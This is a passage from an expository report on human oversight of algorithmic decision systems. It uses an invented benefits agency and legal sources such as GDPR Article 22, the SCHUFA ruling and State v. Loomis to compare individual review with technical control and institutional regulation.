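# Oversight of AI by regulation and technical control, compared with human review of single decisions

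## What is overseen: a decision, a system or the use of a system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people supervising computer systems that make or inform decisions. Courts use such systems to score defendants before trial, welfare agencies to assess claims, and hospitals to read scans. The systems make mistakes, which oversight is supposed to prevent or correct. Legislators rely on it heavily. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found twenty that restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means. Canada's rules for high-risk systems in federal agencies require a human to make the final decision. Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition in some cases, but only if high-impact decisions receive meaningful human review.

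Human oversight can mean checking a decision, supervising an AI system, or deciding whether an organisation may use the system at all. An argument for or against one of these often doesn't apply to the others.

### An invented benefits agency

A hypothetical agency handles 40,000 benefit claims a year, and a statistical model recommends whether to stop or continue the payment for each claim. The model is wrong on 3% of claims, which is 1,200 a year, or about five every working day. Some of these errors would stop payments to people who are entitled to them, and the others would continue payments to people who are not.

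A caseworker compares a model's recommendation to stop a claimant's payment with the file, notices that the model took no account of a medical certificate, and rejects the recommendation. The claimant keeps her income, but the caseworker's decision does not change the model. It will make the same error with the next certificate, and that claim may go to a colleague who is in more of a hurry.

At head office an analyst tracks the model's error rate by re-examining 400 randomly chosen finished claims each month. At a rate of 3%, she expects to find 12 errors. If a software update doubles the rate to 6%, she expects 24. At the old rate, chance alone would produce 24 or more less than once in 500 months, so she has good reason to think that something has gone wrong, and she can switch the model off. The caseworker, who sees perhaps 100 claims a month, would go from three errors to six. At the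 old rate, she would see six or more by chance about one month in twelve, so even if she noticed every error, she would have little chance of recognising the fault. The analyst's samples, however, cover only 4,800 claims a year and contain about 144 of the 1,200 errors. She can estimate roughly how many other people the errors affected but cannot identify them.

A legislature, or a regulator acting under a statute, decides whether the agency may use the model at all. It might permit the model for housing benefit and forbid it for disability benefit, or require the agency to publish its error rates and to warn claimants before it stops a payment. It does not review individual cases, but it alone can decide that a 3% error rate is too high, or that a model should not be used for such decisions even at 0.3%. It also has the final say on what counts as an error. If the agency's programmers misread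 the statute, the agency can unlawfully cut off thousands of people even though the model follows their rule perfectly. The analyst will still find an excellent error rate, because the analyst measures the model against the same rule.

| Who acts | What they examine | When | What they can do | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | One recommendation on one claim | Before the payment stops | Accept, change or reject it | The fault that produced the error |
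| Analyst | The model's error rate over many claims | While the model is in use, month by month | Adjust, restrict or switch off the model | Past errors outside her sample |
| Legislature or regulator | The agency's use of a model for this purpose | Before introduction, and again at any later review | Permit, forbid, set conditions, penalise | The single claim |

### What different writers call oversight

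In a footnote, Green limits "human oversight" to human judgment "at the moment an algorithm renders a specific prediction or decision". His example is a judge who must decide whether to follow a risk-assessment algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. He distinguishes this from democratic and institutional ways of governing algorithms, such as people's councils and public task forces. His conclusion that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies ask of them therefore applies to the review of single decisions, not to human supervision of algorithms in general. His remedy, which he calls institutional oversight, itself depends on people throughout, and it requires agencies to justify an algorithm in public before they adopt it.

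European policy documents define oversight more broadly. In April 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission presented its ethics guidelines for AI. The Commission's web page on them, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), lists three approaches to oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Commission policy paper published the same day as the guidelines, defines these approaches in a footnote. A human in the loop intervenes in every decision cycle of the system, which the Commission considers "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene during the design cycle and monitors the system's operation. A human in command can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and can decide when and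 how to use it.

"Human-in-command" is defined too loosely to mean only the legislature's power to refuse a system. The definition includes deciding "when and how to use the system in any particular situation", and a decision not to use it also concerns "a particular situation". This describes the director of an agency that already owns a model at least as well as it describes a parliament. The definition also includes ensuring that people can override a decision made by the system, which is the power the caseworker needs. So the term does add the choice not to use AI, as its supporters would want, but it combines that choice with different kinds of power and doesn't specify who holds them.

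In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw on management theory and earlier work on autonomous weapons. They call the whole field supervision and divide it into control and oversight. Control means operational measures, taken before or during use, that aim to prevent failures. Oversight means what people do afterwards, together with policy and governance at any time. They adapt a grid that sets three periods (before, during and after deployment) against three layers: the technical layer, the sociotechnical layer in which people and machines work together, and governance. Control covers the technical and sociotechnical measures before or during use, which make up four of the nine cells. In the invented agency, a cap built into the software on how many payments it may stop in a day would be control. So would the caseworker's approval, because Manheim and Homewood list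 human-in-the-loop arrangements under human control. A claimant's later appeal and the agency's liability for the harm would be oversight.

Some cases are hard to place in the grid. Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active oversight", in which a person monitors a running system and steps in. They count red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail before its release) as oversight too, although it comes early and is hardly governance. They seem to rely on an older distinction from research on company boards, between a controller, who can start, limit or end an action, and an overseer, who watches what others do. They accept that watching alone prevents nothing, so oversight that is meant to prevent failures needs some means of control. On this reading, the analyst is overseeing when she re-examines her 400 claims and controlling when she switches off the model.

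A third way to divide the field is by organisational layer. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output and intervene to mitigate its risks. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, places the activity "typically at runtime", meaning while the system is in use.

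Gaube and colleagues separate a task from its oversight. In their hospital example, an AI tool highlights suspect regions on head scans and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage. The task layer includes the tool and the radiologists and emergency clinicians who review its flags and make the decisions. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits those decisions and the safety officers who watch for a decline in the tool's performance.

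They then divide the oversight layer into three types. Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people review many outputs together and recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system, or change how staff work with it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might respond to patient reports by ordering the developers to retrain a model. Legislatures and regulators are outside all of these layers, in a wider structure of risk management.

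This scheme is useful to a hospital manager because it assigns duties to posts. It is less clear about doctors who use the tool, because the same person could be both part of the task and an overseer. A clinician who reviews the tool's flags counts as part of the task, but the scheme's example of real-time oversight is a radiologist who corrects an error in an AI-generated report for a specific patient.

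The broadest usage comes from regulation in general. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, describe oversight as the process of ensuring that organisations, technologies and individuals comply with rules and standards. They add that the overseer need not be human. They think technology is preferable for monitoring an electricity grid, where there is far more data than people can handle. By that definition, everyone in the invented agency takes part in oversight, and so does the software that counts the errors.

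### Gates and switches

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, takes human oversight to concern systems in use. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast (2026), he described it as how humans oversee automated systems "during their runtime". In earlier work, he distinguished human involvement that is constitutive of a decision from involvement that corrects it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) develops this distinction into a full taxonomy. Baum and Laux think that describing people as "in" or "on" a loop obscures the causal difference that matters.

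They define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and as on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but that person can prevent, modify or override them. They call the first a gate and the second a switch.

Requiring a caseworker's approval and allowing her to object have different effects when she is absent. Suppose an agency stops a payment only after a caseworker has signed. If she falls ill, the claimant keeps receiving money. If the payment instead stops after ten days unless she objects, and she is ill, the claimant loses the money. Her screen, her training and the recommendation in front of her may be identical under both procedures. Engineers have long ranked automation on a numbered scale, and Baum and Laux point out that these procedures sit at neighbouring levels, five and six, which suggests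 that the machine has gained only a little more authority. In their view, the human's role has changed in kind. When a signature is mandatory, the payment cannot stop without it, even if the caseworker signs without thinking.

People on the loop can act at different times. In the synchronous mode, someone watches the system run and can step in before an output takes effect. In the asynchronous mode, someone reviews logs daily or weekly and changes how the system will behave in future, which fits the analyst and her monthly samples. If the agency held back each batch of decisions until she had looked at it, Baum and Laux would call her synchronous, though slower, because her correction would still arrive before the harm. In the anticipatory mode, people set the boundaries of permissible decisions in advance and revise them as they see what happens. Revision must be possible, because a choice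 that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts as design.

For Baum and Laux, a human overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor an AI system, and in a position to monitor it and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. This demands more than an on-the-loop role but does imply one, so a caseworker who must approve every decision is not an overseer by virtue of that approval. She is part of the process that someone else should oversee. One person can hold both roles, as a driver may choose the destination and also watch over the automated driving, but Baum and Laux regard the combination as a problem for designers to mitigate, since a person who helps run a process easily loses critical distance from it. They use the distinction between the roles to contrast two European provisions. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based solely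 on automated processing, and its wording seems to require a person to approve each decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which demands effective oversight of high-risk systems, requires on their reading a person who can effectively intervene in the system's operation.

Baum and Laux add a separate dimension for how independently a person thinks, because the person's causal position does not show this. They ask whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgment by other means. If so, they call the arrangement complementary, as when a judge weighs a risk score alongside legal reasoning and her own impressions of the case. A surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display that marks tissue boundaries is in a hybrid arrangement, because the display supplies part of what the surgeon perceives and the same judgment could not have been reached without it. Their most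 awkward case is a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and has, over months, adopted its way of assessing risk. She can override any alert, but her sense of which alerts to override comes partly from the system she is supposed to check.

The same may happen to the hypothetical caseworker. She brings a second opinion if she reads the claimant's file before the recommendation, but she may have little to add, however hard she works, if her screen shows only the facts the model weighted heavily.

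### Where the vocabularies collide

Green uses a judge with a risk score as an example of human oversight. Baum and Laux use nearly the same example to illustrate a human in the loop, a role that falls outside oversight as they define it. They agree with Green about what the judge does, but not about whether to call it oversight.

The disagreement applies to all three acts in the benefits agency. Some entries below are inferences, because none of these writers discussed such an agency.

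| | Caseworker who must approve each stop | Analyst | Legislature or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Human oversight | Outside his definition | Institutional governance, a separate category |
| European Commission | In the loop | On the loop | In command, on a generous reading |
| Manheim and Homewood | Human control | Oversight when she measures, control when she switches off | Oversight, at the governance level |
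| Gaube and colleagues | Part of the task, or real-time oversight | Systemic oversight | Outside the three layers, in the wider structure |
| Baum and Laux | In the loop, and not an overseer on that ground alone | On the loop, and an overseer if prepared and able to act | Mostly outside their scope; anticipatory if it sets revisable conditions on a live system |

These differences in definition matter in practice because laws and contracts use the terms. If a statute requires the agency to provide "human oversight", the agency would have to hire caseworkers under Green's definition, but train analysts and give them the authority to intervene under Baum and Laux's. Advice that makes sense under one definition can also seem contradictory under another. The European Commission advises that the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the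 system needs. Manheim and Homewood count governance as a form of oversight, so in their terms the Commission is recommending more oversight for systems that have less of it.

Baum and Laux's test for who is in the loop is the easiest of these definitions to apply, because an inspector can ask what happens to a claim when nobody acts on it. Their restriction of "oversight" to people outside the decision chain is harder to adopt, since it conflicts with the plain meaning of many of the policies that Green collected. Green's distinction between a decision and an institution is clear, but it does not cover the analyst, who governs neither a single claim nor the agency.

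### Where the system ends

Part of the conflict comes from where the system's boundary is drawn, rather than from careless vocabulary. Manheim and Homewood describe a factory in which an automated line makes products and a human inspector rejects the defective ones. An engineer can describe the same factory in two ways. In the first, the inspector stands outside the production line, actively oversees it and removes its failures. In the second, the whole factory is a single sociotechnical system with a human in the loop, and the inspector is a component of it.

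Manheim and Homewood treat the choice of boundary as a management decision about how to document the system's supervision, and they insist that it has practical consequences. The benefits agency example shows one. Suppose caseworkers review all 40,000 recommendations, catch 40% of the wrong ones, and mistakenly reverse 1% of the right ones. (These rates, too, are invented.) If the agency draws the boundary around the model alone, it can report that the model makes 1,200 errors a year and that caseworkers catch 480 of them. If it draws the boundary around the model and caseworkers together, it reports 1,108 errors, a rate of 2.8%, because caseworkers miss 720 of the model's errors and add 388 of their own. Both reports are accurate, but an agency that publishes only the first will look a good deal safer than it is.

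The same question arises inside software. A developer's standing instructions may be all that stops a chatbot from producing dangerous text. Manheim and Homewood count such instructions as part of the system, because they are a control that operates before or during use. If a user gets access to the model without them, the control has failed or someone has bypassed it, which is different from the system never having had a control.

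Baum and Laux reach a similar conclusion using the example of a self-driving car. The car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, so for lane changes the human is in the loop. It chooses its own route around traffic unless the human overrides it, so for routing the human is on the loop. It brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct, but if a person can adjust how readily it brakes, that person influences its behavior in advance. Whether the car has a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant. Courts also have to determine what counts as the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case, which Baum and Laux cite, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself constitute an automated decision. A lender that regards the score as a mere input to a later decision may therefore have misidentified where the decision is made.

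### The terms from here on

Since the labels conflict, it is safer to sort by what a person or a mechanism acts upon.

Individual review means that a person examines one AI output and can accept, change or reject it. The caseworker does this whether the payment waits for her signature or goes ahead unless she objects. An appeals officer does it when he reopens a single claim after the payment has stopped. This definition applies wherever one draws the system's boundary. A reviewer's decision to depart from the recommendation is called an override.

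Technical control means the limits, tests, logs, monitoring and stop mechanisms in or around a system that act on its behaviour as a whole. Examples are the daily cap on stopped payments, the analyst's error rates and her power to switch off the model. Unlike Manheim and Homewood's "control", technical control as defined here includes monitoring after the event and excludes the caseworker's approval.

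Institutional regulation means the rules and bodies that determine whether, where and on what conditions an organisation may use a system, and that can penalise the system's users or makers. System-level oversight means both technical control and institutional regulation. The deployer is the organisation that uses a system, here the benefits agency, and the provider is the organisation that built it.

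This report uses "in the loop" and "on the loop" roughly as Baum and Laux do. A person in the loop must act before each decision takes effect, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. The report uses "human oversight" only where a law or an author does, and its meaning then depends on the context. "Human-in-command" is used too inconsistently to be of much further help.

The categories can overlap in one person's work or in one document. When the analyst finds a wrongly stopped payment in her sample and restores it, she carries out individual review while monitoring the model. A statute that requires caseworkers to approve every decision to stop a payment is institutional regulation that mandates individual review. If caseworkers turned out to miss most of the errors, that would be a reason to rewrite the statute, but the legislature could still forbid the model.

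## The case for human review of each decision

In the invented benefits agency, a caseworker saved a claimant's income by noticing a medical certificate that the model had not taken into account. People who want a human to review every serious decision have cases like this in mind. They argue that no general rule can foresee every claimant's circumstances, that an agency owes reasons and a hearing to anyone it is about to harm, and that somebody must be able to stop an error in time. Legislators and courts have accepted much of this, but they often provide less protection than these arguments would justify.

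### Rules and exceptions

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, traces the argument about rules to Aristotle. Aristotle said that like cases should be treated alike, but also that some matters, including human behaviour, cannot be described correctly in general terms. The idea of individual justice comes from the second remark: a decision-maker should assess a person on her own qualities and circumstances rather than on generalisations about people who resemble her. German lawyers call this *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case.

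A more detailed model does not meet this demand. Under a computer science standard called individual fairness, a model must give similar people similar results. Binns points out that such a model still gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so it only sorts people into smaller groups. If the benefits agency recorded 200 facts about each claimant instead of 20, two claimants who matched on all 200 would still get the same recommendation, even if their circumstances differed in other ways. A human reviewer can look at information outside the model and consider mitigating circumstances. Binns concludes that a human in the loop "may be able to serve" individual justice.

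Human reviewers generalise too. A caseworker who believes a medical certificate is relying on what she knows about doctors. The advantage of individual review is that she can decide, while reading the file, that a fact nobody listed in advance matters, whereas the model's designers chose the relevant facts before the claimant applied.

In an earlier essay, *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*, Binns (2018) compares machine learning to a rule the mathematician Laplace devised for predicting from experience alone. If something has happened on all *n* occasions so far, the rule puts the probability that it will happen next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After some 1.8 million recorded sunrises, the probability of another is about 0.9999995. The calculation uses no astronomy and does not explain why the sun rises. A lender's model likewise shows that 60% of similar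 borrowers defaulted, but this borrower will either default or not, and he may act differently from them. Binns considers that possibility a reason to leave room for human discretion.

Engineers can respond by collecting more data until the model catches the exceptions. Binns replies that the necessary data may never exist. A bank that refuses everyone with a low credit score never finds out which of them would have repaid. A clerk would not know either, but a clerk with discretion can lend to one of them anyway, and the bank then learns whether that person repays.

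These arguments assume that people with discretion use it to look closely at the individual, but the evidence on judges is not encouraging. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees with few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions, which suggests that many judges follow a short rule of their own. The paper still gives grounds for a power to override a rule, because the data may contain an error or the case may have unusual features that make the rule unreliable. These grounds support discretion in exceptional cases, but they support reviewing every case only if nobody can tell beforehand which cases are exceptional.

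### What a score leaves out

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, accept that human decisions are often bad but deny that this makes an algorithm's decisions better. They argue that an algorithm decides differently and so changes what the decision is about.

Solove and Matsumi argue, in part, that turning a person's life into data removes whatever the system cannot process, so the record shows what she did but not why. A benefits database may show that someone missed three appointments, but not that her parent was dying. Solove and Matsumi compare such a record to a plot summary of a Shakespeare play, which is accurate but leaves out the most important part. They also expect measurable factors to crowd out the others, even when the measurable ones are not the best to use.

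Their argument about values goes further. Unlike the question of whether a defendant committed a crime, the question of how long his sentence should be has no correct answer, at least until someone has chosen a theory of punishment. An algorithm can estimate the risk that he will offend again, but someone must still decide how much that risk should weigh against his youth or his remorse. The risk also depends partly on what happens to him in prison, and so on the sentence itself. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects that predictive algorithms used in courts draw their authority from knowledge of populations, while the law is committed to evaluating each defendant carefully as an individual.

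The point about information is weaker than it once was, because a language model can read a claimant's letter about her dying parent, which a scoring model with fixed fields could not. The point about values still holds, because it concerns who is entitled to decide how much the letter should count.

Solove and Matsumi want people to make such decisions, but they doubt that people do well when they check an algorithm's output, and they cite experiments in which reviewers deferred to it too readily. They also expect outside pressure to follow the score, because only officials who depart from it will have to justify themselves at length. Their argument therefore supports having a caseworker decide a claim herself more strongly than having her approve a recommendation.

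### Reasons and a hearing

A hearing lets the person affected add information missing from the file. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, connect this to the legitimacy of law. People subject to a legal system should be able to tell their own story, and they can do so only if they know which story they have to counter. A claimant who learns that the agency stopped her payment because she missed appointments can explain why she missed them, but if she learns only that her risk score was 71, she doesn't know what to explain.

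People do object to automated decisions in these terms. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experimental studies in which participants judged hypothetical decisions accompanied by different styles of explanation. Participants complained of arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. One thought it unfair to refuse a man a loan by comparing him with other borrowers, because "He isn't the same person". The style of explanation affected participants' sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles side by side, so the researchers doubted that there is a best way to explain such decisions. These findings about attitudes show that people other than philosophers also want individual treatment, but they do not show that a human reviewer would satisfy that demand.

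The kind of reason the agency gives also matters. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, distinguish explaining what a rule is from justifying why it is that way. On their account, an institution is accountable when it must justify its conduct to someone who can sanction it if the justification is inadequate. A caseworker can tell a claimant which facts counted against her and listen to her reply, but usually cannot justify the agency's choice of model, because someone else made it. Gillis and Simons want institutions to justify their systems to regulators with the power and expertise to question them, and they consider explanations to isolated individuals a poor substitute. But a claimant who wants her payment restored this week needs someone to hear about the certificate, and a regulator's inquiry into the model will not give her that hearing.

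Some writers hold that being judged by a machine on an important matter is degrading in itself. Crootof and colleagues separate a strong and a weak form of this view. In the strong form, the mere presence of a human decision-maker shows respect. In the weak form, the human makes the process less degrading by doing something useful, such as considering individual context or letting the affected person contest the decision. Evidence about error rates cannot refute the strong form, but it is hard to see how an official who signs without reading shows a claimant respect. The weak form avoids that difficulty because it applies only when the official does something useful.

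### Nine jobs for the human in the loop

Crootof and colleagues criticize policymakers for putting a human in the loop without saying what that person is there to do. They take no position on whether people or algorithms should decide. They list nine purposes the human might serve. Several may apply at once, and not all are meant to make decisions more accurate. For some of these roles, they explain what the reviewer needs, and the last column of the table below extends their reasoning to the caseworker.

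| Role | What the person is there for | What the caseworker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix factual errors, adjust to unusual circumstances and counter bias | The file, enough time and the power to change the result |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it breaks down | A stop control and a manual procedure to fall back on |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision | Insight into how the model reached its result, but not the power to change it |
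| Dignitary | To treat the claimant as a person | Real attention to the claimant and her case |
| Accountability | To answer for the decision | Authority, information and time, without which she merely absorbs blame |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about the risks | Her presence |
| Friction | To slow the process down | A rule that nothing happens until she acts |
| Warm body | To preserve a human job | Her presence |
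| Interface | To enter information and pass on results | Access to the system, but no say in the outcome |

The corrective role includes three tasks. The first is correcting errors, such as when a caseworker spots a wrong date of birth. The second is situational correction, which is needed when a model is right about people in general but not about the person in question. For example, a model may estimate the risk of an operation on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, and a doctor corrects the estimate for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. The third is correcting bias, where a result may fit the data accurately and still reflect an injustice recorded in the data.

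Crootof and colleagues illustrate error correction with a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud and began taking their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The difference suggests that reviewers stopped many false accusations before the state took anyone's money. However, the reviewed cases may have differed from the others from the start, and an error rate of 44% is still unacceptable.

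The list helps to show what evidence would count against individual review. If experiments find that reviewers miss most errors, that weakens the case for the corrective role. A slow and mediocre reviewer can still fill the friction role. The interface role is also unaffected, since a doctor can deliver bad news without having helped to reach the diagnosis. But a legislature that justifies a review requirement by the harm it will prevent is relying on the corrective role, even if it doesn't say so, and has to show that reviewers can fill it.

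### How review became a legal requirement

Green's survey found 20 policy documents that restrict "solely" automated decisions, another 14 that stress human discretion, and 7 more that require human input to be "meaningful".

The largest group consists of twenty enacted or proposed laws, many modelled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Kenya, Argentina, South Africa and Mauritius prohibit solely automated decisions by default. Brazil and Uganda permit them but require protections for the people affected. At least twelve of the laws give a person who has received such a decision the right to have a human review it.

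Ten of the 14 documents that stress discretion concern two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, in criminal justice and child welfare. They include manuals and statements from the tools' developers and users. Northpointe, which developed the criminal risk tool COMPAS, wrote that staff should use their professional judgment and override the computed risk where appropriate. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania told critics of its child welfare tool that supervisors had full discretion. These organisations had an interest in reassuring the public, so the documents are better evidence of how they defended the tools than of a settled view about justice.

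Five of the seven documents that ask for meaningful input are policy guidance. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three recurring elements: the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the recommendation. The data protection authorities of the EU and the UK both added that a token gesture or a rubber stamp does not count as meaningful input.

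### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 is the best-known of these provisions. It applies when a decision about a person rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit is clearly significant enough. Profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, counts as automated processing.

If all of these conditions hold, the organisation may not make the decision in this way unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would more likely rely on a statute. Article 22 requires the statute to contain suitable safeguards, but does not list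 them. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive information such as health data, so an agency whose model processed medical certificates would need the claimant's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Human involvement therefore matters at two points. If a person takes part before the decision is made, it can fall outside Article 22, because it no longer rests "solely" on automated processing. Where the law permits automation, a person who intervenes afterwards is a safeguard. Green criticises both arrangements. Read literally, the provision lets an organisation avoid its duties by adding a nominal human, which rewards rubber-stamping. Intervention on request comes after the harm, and only for people who know about the right and have the means to use it. If a claimant misses her rent while she waits, the review has not stopped the error in time, which was the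 argument for having it.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the first of these gaps in December 2023, in the *SCHUFA* case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment obligations and supplies this score to lenders. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, since the bank had refused the loan.

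The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score almost always led banks to refuse. The Court also noted that if the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to disclose the logic behind it, because it had made no decision, and the bank could not disclose the logic because it did not have it. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

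After *SCHUFA*, an organisation cannot rely on simply having a human at the end of the process, because the test is how much her decision depends on the score. The ruling gives no percentage, however, and it concerned two separate companies. If the benefits agency bought its recommendations from a provider and its caseworkers followed 99% of them, a claimant would have a good argument that the recommendation was the decision. At 80%, the answer is much less certain. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because caseworkers who read every file carefully would almost always agree with a model that was almost always right.

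### Reforms in Brussels and London

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the opening of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The article now begins with a person's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The new wording would instead list the circumstances in which an organisation may make them. The exceptions would still be contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent, but the contract exception would become wider, because an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A critic can now object that a bank does not need to automate its loan decisions because clerks made them for generations, and the new wording would remove that objection. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The original Article 22 applies unless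 the European Parliament and the Council both adopt the change.

The UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles. The general restriction on solely automated decisions now covers only significant decisions that use sensitive data. For other significant decisions, an organisation may automate on almost any lawful ground if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision came from profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

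The Act thus demands more of a human reviewer whom an organisation cites as proof that a decision was not automated, but gives the organisation less reason to employ one. For most decisions, UK law now lets people ask for human review afterwards. This preserves much of the argument that people are owed reasons and a hearing, but largely gives up on stopping errors before they do harm. It also falls well short of a general right to a human decision, which Huq argues against in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020).

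### *State v. Loomis*

American courts reached a similar compromise through the idea of discretion. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

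Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He said that he could not test how COMPAS worked because it was a trade secret, that it could not support an individual sentence because it compared him with other offenders, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments in 2016 and allowed judges to consider the scores within limits. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they must explain the other factors that support the sentence. Every report containing the scores must carry written warnings about the tool's weaknesses, including that it identifies groups of high-risk offenders and not particular high-risk individuals.

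The court's reasoning relies heavily on the judge's discretion. It answered the complaint about group data by saying that COMPAS is "merely one tool" and that a judge is free to accept parts of the assessment and reject others, so she can disregard a score that does not fit the defendant. *Artificial Administration in Action* presents the ruling sympathetically, as an attempt to fit a bureaucratic instrument to the moral judgment that sentencing requires.

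Green thinks the court contradicted itself. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the scores, but it also hoped that scores would improve sentences, which they can do only by changing some of them. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score if it may only accompany a sentence the judge would have reached anyway.

The best reply is that a score can influence a decision without determining it. Courts still read character references, which can count in a defendant's favour without settling his sentence. The ruling also allows a judge to consult scores when she decides whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, or when she sets the conditions of that supervision. For example, a score could lead her to order weekly instead of monthly meetings with a probation officer. On this reading, the remark about the same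 sentence explains why Loomis in particular lost his appeal, and does not forbid a score from ever making a difference.

This reply gives the ruling a purpose, but a factor with real weight will sometimes tip a close case. The defendant then goes to prison because of a score that, by the court's own rule, is not allowed to determine whether he does. The judge would have to notice that this had happened, and Green doubts that she could, because people unknowingly give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises. The court's warnings may not help much either. Solove and Matsumi cite an experiment in which the warnings had no significant effect on participants' decisions.

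Discretion can justify letting a judge see a score if she can give it the weight it deserves, but not if the score is too unreliable to deserve any. Green advised the court to examine the tool itself and keep it out of the courtroom if it was not good enough. A judge with one defendant in front of her is badly placed to examine the tool.

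## The case for institutional regulation of algorithms

If a judge cannot examine COMPAS from the bench, someone else has to examine it before any judge sees a score. Under Green's alternative to human oversight, an agency would first have to show that an algorithm belongs in a decision at all, and only then discuss who reviews its output. Green objects to reviewer requirements because reviewers perform badly and because the requirements let an agency skip the question of whether to use the algorithm. The second objection would hold even if reviewers performed well.

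### How a reviewer becomes a loophole

If the law merely requires a human reviewer, an agency can respond to criticism that its model is inaccurate by saying that staff are free to override any result. Green thinks this answer avoids the criticism, and that a model that is tolerable only with frequent overrides is not ready for use. Officials want overrides either because they distrust the model's accuracy or because the model leaves out something the decision has to take into account, as pretrial risk scores leave out much of what a judge must balance. In both cases, Green would have the agency repair the model, and drop it if the repair fails.

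Having a human reviewer also lets an agency praise its algorithm while distancing itself from it. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers. According to Green, the service advertised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but responded to public criticism by describing it as a mere "second opinion" that staff had to check. These claims don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can be more accurate than caseworkers on average and still make some mistakes that a caseworker would spot. But the service then needs evidence that its caseworkers do spot those mistakes, and it doesn't have to provide any under a rule that only requires caseworkers to be present.

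Green makes the more radical argument that even perfect reviewers, who follow every accurate recommendation and override every inaccurate or biased one, would lend legitimacy to a system that is unjust when it works as intended. Suppose the invented benefits agency has a rule that cuts off anyone who misses a single appointment, and its caseworkers catch all 1,200 of the model's yearly errors. The agency would then cut off exactly the people the rule covers. Critics of facial recognition and predictive policing object to surveillance and inequality that would remain, or grow, if these tools became more accurate. Good quality control makes their objection harder to press, because an agency can point to its low error rate.

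This argument depends on a prior judgment that the system is unjust, which people dispute. Someone who wants the police to scan crowds for wanted people will count each correct match as a success. Green argues that this disagreement should take place before a body that can reject the system. It also doesn't follow that reviewers are useless, since a legislature could require both advance approval and competent review afterwards. Green himself rejects removing the humans and letting the algorithms run on their own.

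### Why legislators reach for a reviewer anyway

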